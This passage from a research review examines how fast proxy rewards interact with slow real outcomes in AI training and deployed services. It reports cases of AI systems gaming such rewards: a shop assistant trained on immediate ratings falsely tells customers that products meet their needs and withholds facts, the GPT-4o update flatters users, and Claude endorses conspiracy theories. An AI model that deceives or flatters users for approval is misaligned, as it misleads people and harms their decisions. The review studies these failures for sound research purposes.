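Liu and colleagues multiplied the proxy by 0, 0.5 or 1 before adding it to the outcome, which gives nominal outcome weights of 1, 0.67 and 0.5. They tested seven saved versions from these three runs on 120 scenarios kept out of training. "High final belief" in the table means a score above 0.5.

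| Nominal outcome weight | Training step | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | High final belief | Full acceptance among those with high belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 21.7% | 23.3% | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 1 | 80 | 35.8% | 20.8% | 70.0% | 45.2% |
| 0.67 | 60 | 52.5% | 20.8% | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| 0.67 | 70 | 50.8% | 14.2% | 72.5% | 70.1% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 30.0% | 34.2% | 75.8% | 38.5% |
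| 0.5 | 60 | 25.0% | 30.0% | 70.8% | 35.3% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 17.5% | 43.3% | 70.8% | 22.4% |

The intermediate weight did best by a wide margin. A separate run on the proxy alone (w = 0) reached only 19.2% full acceptance, with 37.5% conditional acceptance.

The method compares four conversations about the same scenario. When training uses only the outcome reward, the model learns nothing from a group whose four conversations all earn the same reward. This was true of 21% of groups over the outcome-only run, and about 35% near its end. At the intermediate weight, outcome rewards were identical in 10% of groups, but the proxy rewards still differed in most of those.

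The proxy hardly distinguished full from conditional acceptance. At the intermediate weight, it contributed an average of 0.479 for full acceptance and 0.461 for conditional acceptance, out of a maximum of 0.5. A simulated person who agrees conditionally has already changed their mind almost completely. With more weight on the proxy, the model still changed minds but got a commitment less often.

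Liu and colleagues labelled 5,108 of the persuaders' messages and traced this to particular conversational moves. Spelling out who would do what, and when, was associated with a 16-point higher chance of full acceptance, but it had the worst association with the proxy of any move. Open questions about the person's concerns had the best association with the proxy and no significant association with acceptance.

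Even at a nominal weight of 0.5, the total reward favoured full over conditional acceptance when the strategy scores were equal, because the outcome part differed by 2 and the proxy part by at most 1. The harm came from the next step in training, which divided the outcome part by its spread within each group of four but did not do the same to the proxy part. That roughly tripled the proxy's relative influence. The proxy made up about 16% of the learning signal at the intermediate weight and 27% at the highest proxy weight, so the effective outcome weights were about 0.84 and 0.73 rather than 0.67 and 0.5. Developers who copy a weight from another paper may get a very different mixture if their training method rescales the rewards differently.

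### Why training results would have picked the wrong weight

The run with the most proxy weight looked best on the training scenarios, where its acceptance rate peaked at 58%, compared with 52% for the run with the intermediate weight. Between steps 60 and 80, its acceptance rate rose on the training scenarios, but its full acceptance on the held-out scenarios fell from 25.0% to 17.5%.

Here the outcome itself was misleading when measured on familiar scenarios. Total reward would be no better for choosing a weight, because changing the weight changes what the total measures. The held-out scenarios also came from a different source, involved high stakes far more often, and allowed ten turns instead of six. The preferred weight might therefore depend on the setting, which is a good reason to choose it using cases like those the model will handle in use.

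Each weight had only one training run. With 120 scenarios, the 17-point lead over the best outcome-only version is about 2.6 standard errors, but that does not include variation between repeated runs. The outcome-only model also gained 14 points between step 60 and its last held-out test, at step 80, so it may have been learning more slowly rather than heading for a worse result.

### When the form of the reward matters more than the weight

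Fixing some failures requires changing the reward itself rather than its weight. *NOVER* (2025) trains language models on open-ended tasks that have reference answers but no reliable automatic check. A copy of the model reads the model's reasoning and calculates how predictable the reference answer is. Reasoning that makes the answer more predictable ranks higher and gets more reward.

The full reward has three parts, each between 0 and 1: F for a correct layout, G for the reasoning's rank, and E for reasoning that is both shorter and better than other attempts. The total is F + G + E if the layout is correct and 0 otherwise. All three weights stayed at 1.

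With only F and G, training sometimes produced increasingly long, garbled text and sometimes almost no reasoning. Regularly updating the scoring copy to keep up with the trained model prevented most of these failures. Adding E and the layout condition let training partly recover after a failure, but the failures kept returning. With all these changes, training remained stable for more than 200,000 steps.

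The scoring formula itself may have encouraged the runaway length. Its perplexity score, where lower is better, is

exp(average surprise per answer token / [1 + log(reasoning tokens)])

If the average surprise is 2, 100 tokens of reasoning give a score of 1.43 and 1,000 tokens give 1.29, even though the answer is no more predictable. Changing the weight on G would strengthen or weaken this incentive but not remove it, whereas E works directly against it. *NOVER* did not test the layout condition separately from E, so it is unclear how much the condition contributed to stability.

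### Letting the weight change as results arrive

A running estimate needs no fixed weight, since early results count for a lot at first and for little once the full outcome is known. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) used such estimates to recommend new podcasts on Spotify. The outcome was the number of days on which a listener returned to a show in the 59 days after discovering it.

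The method works in three steps:

1. It learns a prior from past shows. This includes the average listening on each day, how much shows differ, how early differences relate to later ones, and how much individual listeners vary.
2. Each day, it updates its estimate for every new show with whatever its listeners have done so far, including those who discovered the show only recently.
3. It chooses each recommendation by Thompson sampling, the method of random draws that HGM uses to choose agents.

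Here is an invented example of the update. Past shows averaged 1 day of listening in the first week and 3 days afterwards. The standard deviations between shows were 0.5 and 2, and the correlation between the two periods was 0.8, which makes their covariance 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.8. A new show's first 25 listeners average 1.6 days in the first week, and the noise in that average has a variance of 0.0625. The estimate for the later period becomes

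3 + [0.8 / (0.25 + 0.0625)] × (1.6 − 1) ≈ 4.5 days

The same calculation puts the first-week average at about 1.5 days. The estimated total therefore rises from 4 to 6 days, and its standard deviation falls from 2.4 to 1.5, more than seven weeks before the outcome is complete. If the early enthusiasm fades, data from later days will correct the estimate.

In Spotify's data, eight days of listening by a very large audience would explain half of the variation between shows in the full outcome, and a month would explain 95%. In simulations with 200 real shows, McDonald and colleagues compared the method with a rule that used only whether listeners returned the day after discovering a show, and another that waited for the full outcome. All of them used Thompson sampling and differed only in how they used feedback.

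The next-day rule did about as well as the impatient bandit for a month, then stopped improving because it had settled on a few inferior shows. The waiting rule made uninformed choices for 60 days. The impatient bandit's performance was closer to that of a hypothetical rule that received every outcome immediately than to that of the next-day rule or the waiting rule.

Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in a longer paper also titled *Impatient Bandits*, made the simulation harder by replacing the oldest of 60 shows every day, so each show left at about the time its first full outcomes arrived. The impatient bandit's total shortfall from the best available choices was less than half that of either rival. Waiting for full outcomes was no better than using the next-day proxy.

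In a simulation with a fixed set of shows, replacing the fitted prior with an uninformative one made the method perform about as badly as waiting for the long-term outcomes. A new loop with no completed long-term trials would also lack a fitted prior, because it would have no data to fit one.

Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the method's average shortfall, and this limit falls as early results become more informative. In a simple case with one early and one final measure, and a very large audience, early feedback multiplies the limit by √(1 − ρ²) before any final outcomes arrive, where ρ is the correlation between shows' true averages on the two measures. A correlation of 0.8 cuts the limit by 40%, and one of 0.5 cuts it by 13%.

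Spotify then tested part of the method on its users for two months. This version ranked shows by their expected value, without the random draws. The comparison group got recommendations from a model that learned only from discoveries at least 60 days old and gave newer shows a standard value. For recent releases, the new method produced over 50% more listening days per recommendation shown. Across all shows it produced 7% more, although slightly fewer recommendations led to a discovery. The test had no proxy-only group, so the evidence against using the proxy alone comes from the simulations.

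### What remains untested in outer loops

A limited search found no experiment that varied the outcome weight inside an outer loop that selects training policies. Recent studies of outer loops have tested other parts of the design. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which describes a search for better self-rewriting coding agents, removing one component lowered the final score on a coding test from 93.2% to 79.7%, and removing another instead lowered it to 74.6%. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) removed whole stages from a loop that trains models, including the stage that makes short training runs before a full one.

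The evidence on weights comes from single training runs and podcast recommendation. In the training runs, the final result was available as soon as an attempt ended, so giving it more weight added no delay. An outer loop may have to wait a month for that result, or choose using far fewer outcomes, so its best weight could be lower. It could also be higher, because repeated selection may produce larger proxy gains, and the outcome would then need more weight for the loop to reject a harmful change.

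Podcast recommendation involves a long delay, but the method assumes that new shows are random draws from the same population as past ones. That assumption fails for a loop's new plans, since they descend from plans that scored well. Because the early and late measures at Spotify both counted days of listening, the experiments could show the harm from judging too early but not from measuring the wrong thing.

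A direct experiment would run the same outer loop at five outcome weights, including 0 and 1, with at least three repeats of each. It would then compare the final training plans on a later outcome that no run had used for selection. At the scale of ai-trains-ai, which is about 1,750 inner training jobs per run, three repeats would take about 26,000 jobs on small models. Repeating the experiment with outcomes held back for 10 or 50 rounds would show whether the best weight changes with the delay.

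## Evidence from people and deployed services

Most of the loops described so far got their outcome measure from a program, such as a verifier or a simulated person. In services for real people, users usually rate an answer before they know its consequences, and the answer can change what they expect those consequences to be.

### Foresight and hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, study this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's ratings of its answers or choices between them. Their alternative is Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. They define a user's utility as

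U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴺr_N

where rₜ is how well things go for the user t steps after the conversation, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight, and N is the horizon. Someone who rates a conversation as it ends has to guess U. The two ways of estimating it are

foresight value = E[U], given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = E[U], given what a separate model of the world predicts

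Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and a purchase is worth 1 if the television has it and −1 if it doesn't. An assistant that raises the customer's confidence from 50% to 90% raises the foresight value of buying from 0 to 0.8 without changing the television. If the world model assigns a 10% chance that the television has 8K, the hindsight value of buying it is −0.8 regardless of what the assistant claims.

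In hindsight simulation, the user first acts on the assistant's advice. The world model then simulates the result, and the evaluator sees it before giving feedback. The world model does not take the conversation as input, so the assistant cannot make a forecast more favorable by lying, even if the forecast is wrong. For example, if the world model put the chance of 8K at 40% instead of 10%, it would be 40% whether or not the assistant's answer was honest.

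The argument removes only one incentive to mislead. An assistant could still earn reward by steering customers towards products that the world model overrates, so a bad simulator remains a bad proxy. A short simulation can also miss late effects. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

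With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after 50.

### An assistant that pleased its customers

Liang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated shop. Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, advised customers on three products. It could see each product's price and eight features, while the customer had to ask about them. A 70-billion-parameter model played the customer, the evaluator and the world model.

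Each customer had one essential requirement. True utility was −1 for buying a product that lacked it and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, true utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scored 1.

One assistant was trained on feedback given right after the customer's decision, and others on feedback given after the customer had learned whether the purchase met the requirement. The table shows results for PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

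| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero, meaning customers would have done better on average by leaving the shop. Only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, so at least 71% of these customers must have bought a product without the feature they needed. The assistant had learned to falsely claim that products met customers' requirements.

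Hindsight feedback reversed the fall in utility, and most of the benefit remained with the weaker simulator. Both hindsight versions scored much lower on satisfaction than the first assistant, so a developer who compared the three on satisfaction would have chosen the first assistant, which had the lowest utility.

Training with hindsight can also leave room for new ways to mislead customers, because they learned about the product they bought but not about the others. In one conversation, two dishwashers, priced at $770 and $950, had the adjustable racks the customer required. An assistant trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model had them. The customer bought that model and would have found that it met the requirement. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, though the claim was also false. Showing customers the facts about every product would expose such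 claims.

### The same test with people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with an assistant. Half used a model trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with hindsight. Each person rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

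| Training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings differed by 0.05, about a third of a standard error, while the difference in true utility was more than five standard errors. A larger study of first ratings would have estimated their difference more precisely, but it still would not have measured true utility. For the model trained on immediate feedback, first ratings had no significant correlation with true utility.

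Real people took part in a simulated shopping task. They followed an assigned requirement, chose among set questions and read answers generated in advance. The median session took just under five minutes, and nobody spent their own money on a television. The study therefore shows how people's judgements change when they learn an outcome. It does not show how they feel after living with that outcome for a month, which is harder to measure.

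### What simulated users cannot show

Liang and colleagues still used a simulated customer for training, so they compared its choices with people's. In ten scenarios, 30 people each chose between two shops, and the majority agreed with the simulated customer every time. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios are too few to rule out a true agreement rate of about 70%.

Differences are larger in less scripted conversations. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play airline and shop customers in the same 165 tasks. The AI agent serving them succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose language models, up to 77.8% of the time.

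The simulated customers were easier to serve than real people. They volunteered more information at the start and complained less when the agent made mistakes. About half of GPT-4o's messages (49%) were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29%. The simulated customers also tended to rate the service more favourably. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and one attempt to fix the differences by revising the instructions lowered the overall similarity score.

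A self-improving loop could exploit these differences without any intent to deceive. If simulated customers always supply their order number, a change that helps the agent ask for it brings no extra reward, so the loop may discard it. The loop may even select for an agent that never asks, since that agent finishes sooner.

The errors can also be larger for some users than for others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulators were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Switching simulators changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points, which could reverse the choice between two training plans.

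Checking the result automatically may not solve the problem. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these disagreements may come from known faults in the benchmark, and a customer can also be wrong about whether a booking went through.

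The greater difficulty for many services is that nobody knows how to simulate the outcome. A world model can look up a television's resolution in a table, but it has no table for whether a comforting answer will help someone a month later. The persuasion experiment had the same limit, because its outcome was a simulated person's decision.

### The GPT-4o update

Blending a signal from real users into the training objective can make a model worse, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

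ChatGPT's training combined several reward signals, and an update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably also increased flattery.

A small change in the weights can make training encourage flattery. If flattery gains 0.3 on user ratings and loses 0.1 on the main reward, as in the earlier example of a weighted sum, cutting the main reward's weight from 80% to 70% is enough. A developer who adds a third reward without rebalancing the first two can cause this by accident.

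The ratings came from real use, but they were a fast proxy rather than an outcome measure, because users press thumbs-up after seeing the answer but before seeing what follows from it. The main reward was probably a proxy too, although it protected better against this fault.

OpenAI's checks before release shared the same weakness. The new model did well on fixed sets of test questions, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery. Users in a small A/B test also seemed to like the model, but that test relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A separate acceptance test gives little protection when it and the training signal both reward pleasant answers.

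Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The company has since said it will block releases over such concerns even when A/B tests look good.

The case is better evidence that the update failed than of what caused the failure. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison of the update with and without the new reward. The ratings may have caused most of the problem, or the combination of changes may have mattered more.

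OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In August 2025, it reported in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. Neither statement specifies how much weight long-term outcomes receive or the period over which they are measured. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits come later than a thumbs-up, but they can reflect dependence as well as usefulness.

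### A proxy that ranked the options backwards

*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes a more measurable failure at the online marketplace Thumbtack. Thumbtack's system chose which of about five push notifications to send to each user. The outcome was whether the user made a purchase or took a similar valuable step within 30 days. That was too slow for learning, so the system used a same-day signal as its proxy reward.

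Users with a higher same-day signal were more likely to convert (reach the 30-day outcome), but messages with a higher average signal tended to have lower conversion rates, with a rank correlation of about −0.80. This is an instance of the surrogate paradox. Measuring the same signal over a longer window made the correlation positive, which suggests that the short window caused the negative correlation.

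Five messages are very few to support this conclusion. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of −0.80 or lower would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Lee and colleagues also report a wide interval around their estimate. They treat the result as a warning, which seems right.

Lee and colleagues showed the mechanism without this uncertainty in a synthetic test. They used five options with true conversion rates spread evenly from 10% to 30%. The proxy was each user's real outcome plus some noise and a bonus that was largest for the worst option. For example, if the bonus is 0 for the best option and 0.4 for the worst, their average proxy scores are 0.3 and 0.5, so the worst option looks better. Within either option, users who convert still score 1 point higher on average than those who don't.

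Across individual cases, the correlation between proxy and outcome was +0.77. Across the five options, however, the rank correlation was −1.0, so the proxy ranked them in exactly the wrong order. A system that maximised the proxy would choose the option with a 10% conversion rate, half the 20% average from choosing at random.

In a control test, Lee and colleagues gave the largest bonus to the best option instead. The case-by-case correlation was then +0.80, close to the earlier +0.77, but the proxy ranked all five options correctly. A developer could not tell from the correlation alone which proxy was safe.

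Comparing averages across options is a better check, but it can also reveal a problem too late, because the correlation across all options can be positive even when the option with the highest proxy score is a poor choice. In a test on forest-type data, Lee and colleagues gradually gave rare types more weight when training a classifier, and used its confidence as the proxy. At one setting, the policy that maximised the proxy was already 27% less accurate than the best fixed choice, but the correlation across options was still +0.21 and turned negative only at the next setting.

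### Five checks in order

Lee and colleagues propose checking a reward in a fixed order before trusting any estimate of how much it will improve results:

1. **Alignment.** Do options with a higher average proxy score also have better average outcomes?
2. **Need for personalisation.** Does choosing a message for each user beat sending everyone the same good message?
3. **Learnability.** How quickly can the system learn which choices earn the most reward?
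4. **Uncertainty.** Do the past data contain enough information to detect a realistic gain?
5. **Delay.** How long will it take to get a trustworthy result?

Alignment comes first because faster learning is harmful when the reward favors the wrong choices. Passing only justifies running a live test. Lee and colleagues set no numerical thresholds because they think a handful of options is too few to support them.

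The second check is needed because comparing a personalised policy with random choice can overstate the benefit of personalisation. In a simulation where personalisation could not help, a personalised policy still beat random choice by 11.6%. All of that gain came from avoiding poor messages, and the policy did no better than the best single message.

How easily a system learns from a reward depends on the reward's density, or how often it gives a usable signal. Lee and colleagues compared two rewards that favoured the same choices, one available after every message and the other after only 10% of them. Both led to the best policy when the system learned from the whole dataset at once, but when it learned step by step, the dense reward was ahead by as much as 50 percentage points before the two converged.

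With a tenth as many observations, the standard error of each option's average is about three times as large, so the system takes longer to rule out bad options. Suppose every user produces a same-day signal but only one in 50 makes a purchase. Even if purchases arrived immediately, most messages would provide little information about which option was better. A system can therefore learn faster from a dense, well-aligned proxy than from the outcome itself, which is one of the best arguments for using a proxy.

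The fourth check is how much of the log applies to the new policy. If the company picked one of five messages at random each time, a new policy would have made the same choice in only about a fifth of cases. Methods that use a predictive model to fill in the remaining cases can greatly understate the uncertainty in their estimates. On click data from a fashion retailer, one such method gave an interval about 20 times narrower than those from the alternatives, and the true value lay outside it.

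In a simulation where rewards arrived after 14 days, the system had not settled on the best policy within 60 days. More users would let a company detect smaller effects, but it would still have to wait for the first outcomes.

Thumbtack later deployed a reward chosen with these checks and chose 10% of messages at random for comparison. In that random sample, a one-day reward would have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or near the bottom after 25 days. The deployment produced no detectable overall gain, which Lee and colleagues attribute to messages that were too similar for most users. In an exploratory analysis of the one group of users for whom the messages clearly differed, the new policy did 43% better than random assignment. The test did not randomly assign users to the old and new rewards, so it doesn't show that the new one was better.

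### Checking predictions against later revenue

The *Boston Globe* experiments are a more favourable case, since Yang and colleagues could later check their surrogate index against actual revenue. In the first experiment, the newspaper cut the weekly price from $6.93 to $4.99 for eight weeks for 806 of about 45,000 digital subscribers. After 18 months, the researchers compared two policies for choosing who should get the discount, one based on the index and the other on the revenue observed by then.

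The policy based on the index earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber, with a 95% interval from $24 less to $5 more, so the result is consistent with either no loss or a fairly large one. For comparison, the projected gain from targeting discounts instead of offering none, based on the index, was $40 per subscriber over three years.

An index based on only one month of data, when subscribers were still paying the reduced price, did not significantly improve on offering no discounts, but an index based on two or more months did. Choosing discounts by early revenue alone never detectably beat offering none, even with six months of data. The index's advantage therefore came from using the early data to predict later revenue, rather than just from waiting longer.

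Yang and colleagues show that an index can lead to good decisions even if its predictions are inaccurate, because an error matters only if it changes which action looks best for a subscriber. If a discount would earn $30 and the index predicts $5, the newspaper still makes the right decision. An error of the same size would reverse the decision if the real gain were $10 and the index predicted a loss of $15.

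The two policies made the same choice for 72% of subscribers, only slightly more than the 67% or so expected from two unrelated policies that each gave discounts to 21% of subscribers. This comparison is rough because the 21% figure comes from just one of the policies, the one for three-year revenue. Still, it suggests that the policies earned similar amounts partly because the choice made little difference for many subscribers.

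Yang and colleagues estimate that their method was worth $4–5 million over three years across both experiments. Most of that figure is projected from the index, so it is not further evidence that the index was right. They also found some evidence that the relation between subscribers' characteristics and their response changed in the year or so between the experiments.

### What observation adds

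Thumbtack and the *Boston Globe* assigned some options at random, so they could separate the effects of those options from differences between users. Observational studies of a service lack this advantage but can reveal harms that a small experiment would miss.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. At that rate, an experiment with 200 conversations would have at most an 18% chance of including one.

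In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. We would expect this if users reward agreeable but harmful answers, but other explanations are possible because people choose what to discuss and whether to rate the conversation.

Suppose users approve of 80% of rated conversations about relationships and 60% of the others, whether or not the conversations are risky. If 90% of the risky conversations but only 10% of all conversations concern relationships, approval would be 78% for the risky ones and 62% overall. Comparing conversations on the same topic would remove this error, but would not account for differences between the people having them.

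The share of rated conversations with such risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, around the release of new Claude models. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to those models, because the users who gave feedback, or their trust in AI, may also have changed.

Later feedback can also be misleading. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and then told it that they regretted doing so. Others acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Most of these users still believed the theories, so they might report being satisfied if surveyed a month later. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, every buyer learned whether the product was suitable, but people outside an experiment often never get that kind of correction.

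Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so they saw regret only when a user returned to the same conversation and mentioned it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) avoided this limit by tracking participants over weeks of use. Flattering AI consistently made them feel good in the moment, but they became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. A company that looked only at its chatbot's ratings would miss this change, because it happened in conversations with other people.
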